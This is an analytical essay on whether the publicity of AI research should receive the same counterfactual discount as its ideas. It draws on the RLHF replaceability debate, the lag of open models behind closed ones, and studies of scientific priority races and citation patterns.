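# Does the publicity of AI research deserve the same counterfactual discount as its ideas?

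## The discount and the claimed exception

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI try to estimate how much a particular piece of research speeds AI up. They include safety research, since a finding that helps people understand a model can also help them build a stronger one. They usually apply a discount. If another team would have found the same thing a few months later, the first team is responsible only for those few months.

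Publicity is the claimed exception to the discount. How much attention a paper, product release or demonstration gets depends on who put it out and when, and a later equivalent from somebody else may never get the same attention. The claim is that an estimate should therefore count the effects of publicity in full. No single paper makes this whole argument. The numbered version below combines parts from a 2011 philosophy paper on harmful information, forum disputes between 2023 and 2026, and research on how science gets noticed.

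### A safety result with a second use

Should a safety team publish a finding about how language models work if it suspects the finding would also help people build better ones?

One real case is a 2022 study of induction heads by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Induction heads are small mechanisms inside a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. The study argued that they account for most of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Many safety researchers hope the field will one day let them catch a model that deceives its users.

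By December of the same year, other people had found a different use for the idea. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models, which could need less computation than the Transformers behind most language models, did worse on language. They tested small models on two toy tasks that Olsson and colleagues had linked to learning from the prompt. On the induction-head task, where guessing scores 5, two existing state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8, while the Transformer's attention mechanism scored 100. From these results they identified what the state space models lacked and designed a new layer to provide it, which also scored 100. A hybrid model that kept only two attention layers then did slightly better than a Transformer of the same size at predicting web text, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

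In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) said they knew of two papers on making AI systems more capable whose writers confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation. They knew of almost no other capability gains that depended on interpretability research. But they suspected this was because interpretability research did not yet work well, and that better tools would help both safety and capabilities research.

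Publishing a similar result lets other safety researchers check the work and build on it, but it also gives the work to a much larger number of people who care mainly about making models better. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing the riskier findings to a few trusted people first. Companies also restrict publication, partly for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

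### What would have happened anyway

The team is worried about *capabilities acceleration*, which is how much sooner AI systems reach a given level of ability because of some action. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) offers what he calls a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Much of that work was on RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a sample of a model's answers and training then makes the kind they preferred more likely.

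RLHF is a standard example in these arguments because people disagree about whether to count it as safety or capabilities work. Christiano developed it as a first step towards harder safety problems, but it also made language models better products.

The words "because of" in the definition call for a comparison with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the action. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours used to explain this with the example of a surgeon, which its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) repeats. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations probably saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise and saved many of the same patients. The *replaceability discount* is the amount by which we lower an estimated effect because someone else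 would have produced the same thing later.

Under the counterfactual discount, a researcher's contribution to a discovery is how much sooner it was made. In an essay first written for the 80,000 Hours blog, Shulman gives the example of Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose wheat varieties some people credit with saving a billion lives. Shulman argues that others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so his achievement was to bring them forward by years. The discounted effect is smaller than it first looked, but it can still be enormous. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, and at that rate, ending the disease one day earlier would save 2,139 lives.

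The size of the discount depends on how close the next person was to the same result. In a *simultaneous discovery*, two or more teams reach the same result independently at about the same time, so removing any one of them changes very little. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum post, uses "singular" for discoveries at the other extreme, which nobody else was close to making. The *retained weight* of an effect is the share of it that remains after the discount, from 0 if a later event fully replaces it to 1, or *full weight*, if nothing replaces any of it.

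AI is a busy field, so its ideas retain less weight after the discount. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the general rule that in crowded areas somebody else would more likely have done the work soon afterwards. But the discount assumes that a replacement exists, and people can be too quick to assume one does. The 2015 article is a partial retraction for this reason. It says that when a skilled candidate turns down a job, often no suitable substitute is available and the job stays empty.

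*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues against using the discount at all when deciding whether to publish AI research that criminals or other attackers might misuse. It lists ways an attacker might get the knowledge without the paper, including "counterfactual publication", where a different group soon publishes the same research. It says researchers should leave this possibility out of the decision and instead ask what decision they'd want the whole field to make. If every team published on the grounds that another team soon would, the whole field would publish and no one would be responsible. This is a good reason not to let the discount settle what a team should do, but it doesn't change how large the effect of one paper is, and the claimed exception is about the size of effects.

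### Content and notice

A publication can speed up AI in two ways. People can use its content, as Fu and colleagues used the toy tasks. People can also notice it and do something they would not otherwise have done, such as start a project, move to a new field or invest in a company. This second way is the *attention effect*, which is what a publication, release or demonstration causes by being noticed, apart from the technical content it adds.

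Publicity can change how many people read a study without changing its findings. Hobbhahn and Chan mention a study by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a similar distinction in describing the company's policy at the time. Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities "even without publication". A public demonstration need not reveal any methods, so this second concern is about something other than methods. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

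The best-known account of why notice matters comes from Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard, for Bostrom, is a risk that arises from spreading true information, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what gets passed on, and three of his types bear on publicity:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
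- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the detailed specification. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a capable developer needs.
- An *attention hazard* comes from "the mere drawing of attention" to especially potent ideas or data, even when people already know them.

On the third, Bostrom argues that pointing at an idea can do harm even if it is already in the open literature. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to go about it and faces a vast search for the best one, so pointing at a few especially potent ways shortens the search. If a government's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, for example, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising place to look than explosives. Trying to suppress information can backfire too. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret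 Thatcher tried to ban it.

Applying this to AI researchers takes an extra step, because they are not enemies planning an attack. But they do face a large search, since there are far more published ideas than anyone can try, and people learn from a famous result which ones to try first. The research group Convergence Analysis cautions that a hazard is only a risk and may never lead to any harm.

Demonstrations are a borderline case that matters a good deal for AI. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can prompt others to replicate it, and he classes this as an idea hazard. That seems right, because the fact that something can be done is information, and a second demonstration would convey it about as well as the first. In practice, though, a striking release informs and excites people at once, and it is hard to tell afterwards which made them act.

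Perhaps for this reason, people weighing up a publication tend to say little about the attention it could attract. Hobbhahn and Chan list "general hype around AI" separately from the main ways interpretability could speed up capabilities, and rate it much less relevant. Nanda, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, worries about direct effects on capabilities but thinks tracking the indirect ones is too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. If the claimed exception is right, this could be a serious omission.

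### The argument in four premises

Put as strictly as possible, the case for the exception runs like this:

1. Someone else usually finds a technical idea again soon, so its effects deserve a discount.
2. How much attention a result gets depends on who issues it and when.
3. Attention causes further effort on AI capabilities.
4. No later event would make up for the attention that would have been missing.
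5. Therefore attention effects keep full weight, even where the ideas that came with them do not.

Premise 3 is less obvious than it sounds, because attention can also lead people toward helpful work. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that hype about interpretability could draw some researchers away from capabilities work. Premise 4 is the bigger problem, because the conclusion depends on it and it does not follow from premise 2.

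Premise 2 is that different events get different amounts of attention. Premise 4 is that if one of those events had never happened, the later ones would have got no more attention than they did. Premise 2 can be true while premise 4 is false, as in this example with invented numbers. A famous lab announces a result in January, and 100 engineers move into that research area. In June an obscure lab announces much the same result, which is old news by then and brings in 10 more. Source and timing clearly mattered. But if the famous lab had announced nothing, the June announcement would have been news and might have brought in 70. The January announcement therefore added 40 engineers, since the total was 110 instead of 70, but an estimate that gave it full weight would credit it with 100.

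The June announcement makes up the missing 60. The *make-up share* is the increase in a later event's effect when the first event does not happen, divided by the first event's effect. Here it is 60 per cent. (A proper calculation of the retained weight would also account for the delay, since those engineers start five months later.) Premise 4 amounts to the claim that the make-up share is zero, which the first lab's fame does not guarantee. Discoveries also have particular authors and dates, and that does not make them irreplaceable.

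Bostrom's paper explains how drawing attention to a known idea can raise a risk, but it does not address whether somebody else would have drawn the same attention a year later.

Christiano gives a reason to expect the make-up share to be large, at least sometimes. He argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt as people realised their mistake. He calls this an *overhang*, a gap between what is already possible and what people are using or know about. On his account, a quiet period delays much of the attention, which then arrives all at once. Christiano is defending his own research, and he does not measure the effect. Still, premise 4 could fail in this way while premise 2 stays true.

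### Three possible answers

One answer is that attention deserves full weight. This is right only if attention not captured at the time is lost for good, so that the next announcement gets no more notice than it would have got anyway.

Another view is that attention deserves the same discount as the ideas it comes with. If a second team would have published four months later, its announcement would have caused the same excitement then. Shevlane and Dafoe reason in roughly this way about warnings. When a paper warns of a kind of misuse, they ask whether defenders would already have been aware of the problem. If there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology, the warning is redundant.

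Or attention might need a different discount, either smaller or larger than the one for ideas. It would be smaller if the next team to publish were one that nobody listens to. It could be larger because replacing an idea requires someone else to find that same idea, while many different products might persuade investors that AI is worth their money. Participants in the forum dispute over ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, disagreed about this among other things. One side treated the money that followed as an addition to AI investment, while the other thought a later release would have had much the same effect.

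## Why technical ideas are discounted

Premise 1 is that someone else usually finds a technical idea again soon. The argument for this is that AI researchers at different companies read the same papers, train similar neural networks on similar chips, and run into the same problems. When they all have the ingredients of an idea and would all benefit from it, several teams are probably close to it at once. If the first team to find it keeps quiet, the others carry on working, and one of them soon finds it too.

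The first team's contribution is then smaller, but it isn't zero. When a reader of Christiano's post on RLHF argued that work others would have done anyway makes no difference, Christiano replied that the same would have to be true of scaling up language models.

### Four months out of thirty-six

The simplest version of the discount needs only two numbers. Suppose a team publishes a method that saves AI developers some computing time every month, and we count the benefit over 36 months. If the team had kept the method to itself, a rival would have published the same one 4 months later. Developers would then have had the saving for 32 of the 36 months anyway, so the team is responsible for the other 4:

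retained weight = delay ÷ period counted = 4 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.11

About 11 per cent of the effect remains. This percentage depends on the 36 months over which we count the benefit as much as on the four-month delay. If we count the benefit over only 12 months, the same delay leaves 33 per cent. The team has contributed four months' worth of savings in both cases, so it is often clearer to state the effect in months than as a percentage.

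The calculation also assumes that a rival would certainly have published the method. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody else would have done so within the 36 months, the expected retained weight rises from 11 per cent to 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 1, or about 29 per cent, and most of that comes from the case with no rival. Doubling the delay to 8 months while keeping the rival certain would raise the weight only to 22 per cent. A modest chance that there is no rival can therefore matter more than a large error in the estimated delay.

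Getting one method 4 months sooner doesn't bring powerful AI 4 months closer, because one method is a small part of overall progress. Christiano takes this into account when he guesses that his own work brought it a few days closer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he estimates a speed-up of a few tenths of a per cent while he was at OpenAI, and three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days.

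### Discoveries made twice

In many famous cases, two people made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Stein credits the sociologist Robert Merton with assembling 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes an extremely close case of simultaneous discovery. On 11 November 1974, Burton Richter's team and Samuel Ting's team announced the same new particle, and they published in the same issue of a journal. If either team had said nothing, physicists would have learned of the particle almost as soon.

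The three researchers also searched for such cases by computer. They placed 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society in a mathematical space, based on the later papers that cited each one directly or through a short chain of citations. Two papers are close together in this space if later physicists used them in similar ways. The researchers took the closest pairs from the same year as candidates, which gave them 18,417 pairs.

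There were too many of these to check by hand, so the researchers checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. They confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but their definition is too broad for the discount. In 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread a single breakthrough over several papers. These cases don't show that someone else would have made the discovery, so only the other 34 count here. In those, the authors acknowledged that someone else had made the discovery independently. One group, for example, wrote that it had recently become aware of similar work by another.

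A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one team made. Merton's 264 cases would be about 53% of 500 discoveries but only 0.5% of 50,000. Lists also favour memorable cases, such as priority disputes between great mathematicians. Kim and colleagues started from a known number of papers, but they checked only highly cited ones, and their success rate may not hold for the other pairs.

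The record can also make multiple discoveries look rarer than they are. A team that sees its own result in someone else's paper may drop the project, and historians will find only one discoverer. Even when both teams publish, citations can make one of them look like a follower. Kim and colleagues show this with the disruption index, a common measure of how far a paper breaks with earlier work. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass ranks in the bottom 0.1 per cent on this index. It would have ranked in the top 1.3 per cent if Higgs had not cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently proposed the same mechanism.

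To measure how common multiples are, researchers need a list of projects that doesn't depend on whether anyone else was working on them. Structural biology comes close, because its teams deposit their results confidentially in a shared database before publishing. About 5 per cent of projects there were in late-stage races, where a second team had almost finished. That is low if other people usually find the same thing, but the figure leaves out slower teams. A team that would have finished two years later isn't counted, though it still limits the first team's credit to those two years. So the general evidence supports the claim that other people often find the same thing, but it doesn't show that they usually find it soon.

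### How long AI capabilities go unmatched

For AI, there are direct estimates of how long followers take to catch up. Most compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared models using a capability index that combines many benchmark scores. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This test was generous to open models, which counted as level if they came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the estimated lag was six months.

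Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

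In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute puts the leading open models' lag in hacking skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole computer networks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps by itself, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

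AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open models will match the bigger jumps seen in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later open model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

The gap between open and closed models is also not always the relevant one. When a leading company discovers something, its most likely replacement is another leading company, and the leaders are closer to each other. Mythos Preview came from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and both made their jumps in the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the top place on Epoch's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with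 a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had held it for about a year. (Seven weeks is not quite the lag between rivals, since a company can also overtake its own model.)

A more basic problem with using any of these lags as the delay in the formula is that they measure how long it takes to match an announced result, while the discount depends on how long it would take to find the result if no one had announced it. Matching is easier. Once a company has released a model, its competitors know that the thing can be done, and from that alone they know where to put their effort. They can also read whatever the company has published and test the model to see what it does well. They may be able to train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In April 2026, a newsletter in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection asked whether Chinese and open-model developers could compete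 with the frontier by such means.

If the first company had stayed silent, its competitors would have had none of this and might have taken much longer. In the earlier example, if the rival had needed 12 months unaided instead of 4, the retained weight would have been 33 per cent instead of 11.

The lag can also overstate how long an idea takes to find. Open-weight developers often have less money and computing power, so one of them may understand an idea months before it has the resources to use it at full scale. A competitor can also reach the same score by a different method. For capabilities acceleration, this replaces the original idea as well as a simultaneous discovery would, because what matters is when AI systems reach a given level of ability. Four months is therefore probably too short for a really new idea and closer to right for an obvious next step.

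### Was RLHF replaceable?

People who agree about the discount can still disagree about how to apply it to a technique, as they did with RLHF. Another team might have developed RLHF, or a different training method might have served the same purpose.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good answers, works nearly as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which learned from good examples, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. He also argues that as time goes on, RLHF matters more, but it becomes more certain that someone would have built it anyway.

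Another forum commenter pointed out that several other teams were working on instruction tuning around the time OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with suitable responses, and can do much the same thing as RLHF. The commenter concluded that nobody needed RLHF to turn a powerful language model into a chatbot.

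Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had published his post, disagreed. He pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF, except Anthropic. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had worked at OpenAI, and if that group had never taken up RLHF, Anthropic might not have had it either. The 30 physics papers whose authors had duplicated their own work are left out for the same reason.

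Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would help commercial AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

They seem to be imagining different counterfactuals, so an estimate has to specify whose work we are removing. If we remove only Christiano, Schulman could plausibly have replaced him, so Christiano's work retains little weight. If we remove everyone who worked on RLHF for the sake of safety, the replacement has to come from somewhere else, and Habryka saw no other lab that had one ready.

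Habryka also objected to discounting a project's harms but not its benefits. As he remembered it, people had justified their work on RLHF by saying that it might well not happen without them. If that was true, the speed-up it caused should also be discounted less.

When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in early 2023, outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best alternative to RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the alternatives were not good enough for a commercial product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence about how well the alternatives work.

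The history in Christiano's post suggests that the answer also changed over time. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. OpenAI's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. It may have been years ahead of anyone else, but for most of those years the models were too weak for RLHF to make much commercial difference. Dividing the delay by the period counts every month of a head start equally, but the early months were worth very little for RLHF. If other labs would have caught up soon after RLHF became useful, even a lead of several years might come to only a few months of real benefit. The best reason to doubt that they would have caught up that quickly is Habryka's observation that none of them had built it by the time ChatGPT came out.

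## How far attention depends on who publishes and when

Premise 2 is that the attention a result gets depends on who publishes it and when. This needs testing even though famous labs plainly get more notice than obscure ones, because famous labs may also do better work, and the first paper on a subject may have the best idea. To see how much the source and the date matter by themselves, we need cases where different teams announced the same result.

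Simultaneous discoveries are useful for this, because they let us hold the idea almost constant and compare how much notice each announcement got.

### Two teams, one protein

The best evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each project has one right answer, and most teams look for it in the same way, by growing crystals of the protein and firing x-rays at them. Two papers on the same protein are therefore close substitutes. This isn't true in most fields. Two economists who study the minimum wage, for example, may use different data and methods, and both may have something to add.

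Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found pairs of this kind in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure in the archive before publishing it. The archive records the deposit date but hides the structure until its release date, usually two to six months later, at about the time the paper appears. If two teams deposited the same protein before either structure was released, neither had seen the other's answer. Hill and Stein count this as a race, won by the team with the earlier release date.

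Hill and Stein's data contain 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. The archive eventually releases every deposited structure, even if no journal publishes it, so they could also see what happened to teams that lost a race and gave up.

In one of the races, the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University competed to determine the structure of an enzyme joined to its partner protein. Leiden collected its x-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the much less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39, or 43 per cent of the total for the two papers.

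That race was fairly typical. Winning papers averaged 29 citations in their first five years. Losing papers got 21 per cent fewer, which still gave them 44 per cent of the pair's citations. Losing papers also got fewer downloads, news stories and mentions on Twitter.

Researchers expect being beaten to publication to reduce their citations much more than it does. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that a competitor had beaten them with a paper in *Science* that got 100 citations. On average, they guessed that their own paper would get 41. In the real races most like this one, the losers got only about 14 per cent fewer citations than the winners. People who say that a famous AI release took all the attention may be relying on a similar impression, and it would be good to check their claims against data where they exist.

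Teams from the top 50 universities won slightly more races than they lost, so some of the gap could reflect who the winners were. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for each team's track record, university and location, the gap shrank only slightly.

Most of the citation gap comes from which journals the papers appear in. In races where both teams got into a ranked journal, the losing paper had 16 per cent fewer citations, but the difference fell to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein allowed for the journal. So editors cared a lot about which paper came first, but readers hardly seem to have cared. Some losing papers still appeared in journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but in 90 per cent of those cases the journal was already reviewing the paper when the rival's structure came out, and in about 60 per cent it had already accepted it.

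The 21 per cent is harder to apply to AI because an AI company can announce a model on its own website, where no editor can turn it down for being second. Reporters and investors may do some of the same filtering, since a second model with the same abilities is less newsworthy. But they may filter more or less harshly than journal editors, and we can't tell which from the protein data.

The length of the delay also matters. When the two structures came out within about a month of each other, they were cited equally. When they came out eight months apart, the second paper got about half as many citations as the first. Some of this may be because weaker teams take longer, as Hill and Stein warn. Still, followers in AI often trail the leaders by four to eight months, and for proteins, a delay that long was enough to reduce the second team's share of attention a good deal. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi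 k1.5, two similar AI models released on the same day, were much closer to a tie, a case Hill and Stein's results don't cover because they left out races where the releases were less than two weeks apart.

Teams that lost before they had deposited anything had more freedom to respond. On average they released their structures about two years after the winner. Many used the time to add more proteins to the paper or to study the protein's function as well as its structure. Their papers got 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners', not much worse than the 21 per cent for teams that had already finished. This comparison is less reliable, because only determined teams would have carried on and their papers were no longer near-copies of the winner's. But it suggests that a team that was not first can sometimes get attention by offering something else.

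All these figures compare the losing paper with the winning one, but Premise 4 requires comparing the losing paper with how it would have done if the winning one had never appeared. Suppose the winner gets 100 citations and the loser gets 79. Without the winner, the losing team would have been first, and first papers typically get 100 even with a rival paper around. Its paper would therefore probably have gained at least 21 citations, a make-up share of at least 21 per cent. If everybody who cited the winner had cited the other paper instead, the make-up share would have been 100 per cent.

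Hill and Stein never observe a race with one team removed, so we can't tell from their data where in this range the answer is. It could even be below 21 per cent if each paper brings the other more attention, since people may trust a result more when a second team confirms it. But a make-up share of zero, which premise 4 requires, looks very unlikely for papers this similar.

### When the well-known team comes second

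Hill and Stein also looked at who the teams were. They used each team's publication record and university to predict how many citations its papers would normally get, and treated teams above the median as having a high reputation. They then compared the winner's share of the pair's citations in different kinds of race:

| First to publish | Second to publish | First team's share |
|---|---|---|
| High reputation | Low reputation | 65% |
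| Same level of reputation | Same level of reputation | 55% |
| Low reputation | High reputation | 46% |

In these races, being well known affected a team's share of the citations more than publishing first did. A well-known team racing against a little-known one got 65 per cent of the citations when it published first and 54 per cent when it published second, a difference of 11 percentage points. A little-known team that published first therefore got only 46 per cent, 19 points less than a well-known team that published first.

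Better science doesn't seem to explain this. The archive records how sharp each team's x-ray data were and how well the proposed structure fitted them. Hill and Stein found very little difference between well-known and little-known teams on either measure. They suggest that people who don't have time to judge every paper use authors' reputations as a shortcut. The well-known teams might still have written better papers about equally good structures, a difference that wouldn't show up in these measures.

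If a little-known lab announces something that a famous lab was about to announce, most of the attention would probably have come anyway, because the famous lab attracts more than half of it even when it announces second. The little-known lab's announcement should therefore keep a low weight. If the famous lab announces first and the only other team is little known, more of the attention depends on the famous lab. This second case is the best evidence from the protein races for the claimed exception, and it applies much better to famous labs than to everyone else.

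Losing a race also reduced the attention scientists' later work received. Over the next five years, the losing scientists published about as many papers as the winners, but their new papers received 20 per cent fewer citations. The gap was 34 per cent for early-career scientists and 16 per cent for more experienced ones. Attention to one result can therefore carry over to whatever the same people do next. If an AI release makes the company's later releases more newsworthy, an estimate based on that release alone will miss this effect.

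### The same discovery from a company and a university

Biologists citing each other's papers are a rather closed group. Inventors are more like the people we care about, because they use research to build products. They can't read everything either.

Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, tested whether inventors pay more attention to a discovery when it comes from a company. He looked for "paper twins", papers from different teams that report essentially the same discovery. Scientists tend to cite two papers side by side when they think both teams deserve equal credit, so he searched the references of 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals for pairs that were repeatedly cited together. He found 720 pairs that appeared next to each other every time. Among these were 39 sets of twins with at least one paper from a company and at least one from a university.

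The twin papers appeared an average of 2.2 months apart. Bikard also hired postdoctoral researchers to compare anonymous versions of them. They found that the university papers gave more detail, but found no significant difference in how clear, sophisticated or practical the papers were.

Two papers reported the same discovery, that a mutation in a single gene explains why a strain of diabetic mice becomes obese. Millennium Pharmaceuticals published one and Rockefeller University the other. When X-Ceptor, a San Diego company, later patented a way of treating obesity and other diseases, its inventors cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

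In Bikard's study of 479 patents, inventors were 23 per cent less likely to cite a university paper than a company paper reporting the same discovery. When they cited only one of the two, they were twice as likely to choose the company's. But they cited both in 43 per cent of the observations, so the university papers still got attention.

This gap also affected papers from the most prestigious universities, so prestige doesn't explain it. The inventors Bikard interviewed worried that academic findings couldn't be reproduced, and they thought a company had more to lose from being wrong. A scientist at a biotechnology firm said the firm would put a lot of weight on a competitor's published data but would be "a lot more skeptical" of the same paper from an academic lab.

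Location matters too. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Bikard and Marx (2019) studied about 10 million academic papers and compared those from research hubs, where companies in a particular field take out many patents, with those from elsewhere. Companies' patents cited the hub papers about 3.4 times as often, partly because researchers in hubs did better and more practical work. After Bikard and Marx adjusted for that, the ratio fell to 2.1.

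They then compared twins, using 316 papers that reported 147 simultaneous discoveries. Inventors were only 10.1 per cent more likely to cite the paper from the hub. We can't subtract this figure from the earlier ones, because the comparisons with all 10 million papers count citations, while the one with twins looks at which paper a patent cites. Even so, the difference falls from 3.4 times to 10 per cent, so most of the source's apparent advantage may come from the work itself. That is a good reason to distrust any comparison between famous and obscure AI labs that doesn't hold the content constant.

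In both studies, the source mattered most while the discovery was new. Bikard found that the preference for company papers seemed to weaken for patents that came four or five years after the discovery, and Bikard and Marx found that companies relied most on hubs for papers less than five years old. This makes sense if people use the source to guess whether a result is any good, because they no longer have to guess once others have repeated the work. For the same reason, the source may matter less for an AI product that anyone can try in five minutes than for a paper that takes weeks to check.

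A neglected result can also get attention later. Bikard and Marx give the example of Eugene Goldwasser, a biochemist at the University of Chicago who purified erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. He approached several drug companies, but the industry ignored him until Amgen took notice and used his findings to develop Epogen, which became one of the most successful drugs ever. In this case the neglect caused a delay, but nobody knows how many similar results were never picked up.

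Bikard acknowledges that he can't tell how much attention the university's discovery would have got if no company had made it too, because his data always include both papers. His interviews suggest that inventors trust a discovery more when two teams report it. If so, the company's paper may have brought its university twin some attention as well as taking some away.

### Early papers and lucky songs

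A team that publishes a few months late loses some attention, but a team that is late to a whole field may lose much more. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, which physicists took up in large numbers only in the late 1990s. The first tenth of the papers to be published had received an average of 101 citations each, while the second tenth had received 26. The last tenth averaged 0.08, although many of those papers had only just come out.

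Newman explains this with a simple model in which success feeds on itself. Each new paper cites a certain number of older ones, and its authors are more likely to pick papers that already have many citations. The earliest papers get cited because there is little else to cite, and this gives them a lead that keeps growing. If t is a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest, the model predicts an average of

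citations = r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

where r reflects how readily people cite a paper that has no citations yet, and α how rare the very highly cited papers are. Newman's best fit for network theory was r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With these values, a paper that appeared 1 per cent of the way through the sequence should have about 227 citations. One that appeared 10 per cent of the way through should have 32, and one from the middle should have about 5. The content of the papers doesn't enter into the formula at all.

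In this model, a team that publishes early gets many times more notice than one that publishes late, but the advantage comes from its place in the queue. If the first paper had never appeared, the second would have moved up and received most of the citations that the first one got. The early team's advantage is therefore not a reason to count attention in full. Premise 2 clearly holds here, but premise 4 is false because the make-up share is close to 100 per cent.

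The model takes the number of papers as given, so it can't show whether an exciting early paper brings more people into the field.

Real papers don't follow the formula exactly. Newman found some late papers with far more citations than their order of publication would predict, so content also matters. He found no first-mover advantage in research on stem cells in adult brains. He thinks this is because the subject never became a separate field, so even its first papers had to compete with everything already published on related questions. A new result in a crowded part of AI may face the same competition.

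Newman's early and late papers were also about different things, so some of the early ones may have deserved their lead. An experiment with songs avoids this problem. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. More than 14,000 people took part. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so the experiment was like running history eight times.

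The hits differed from world to world. A song called "Lockdown" ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see what others had chosen, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Quality set some limits, since the songs people liked most when choosing alone rarely flopped and the ones they liked least rarely became hits. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere, depending on early luck. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, the hits pulled further ahead and became even harder to predict.

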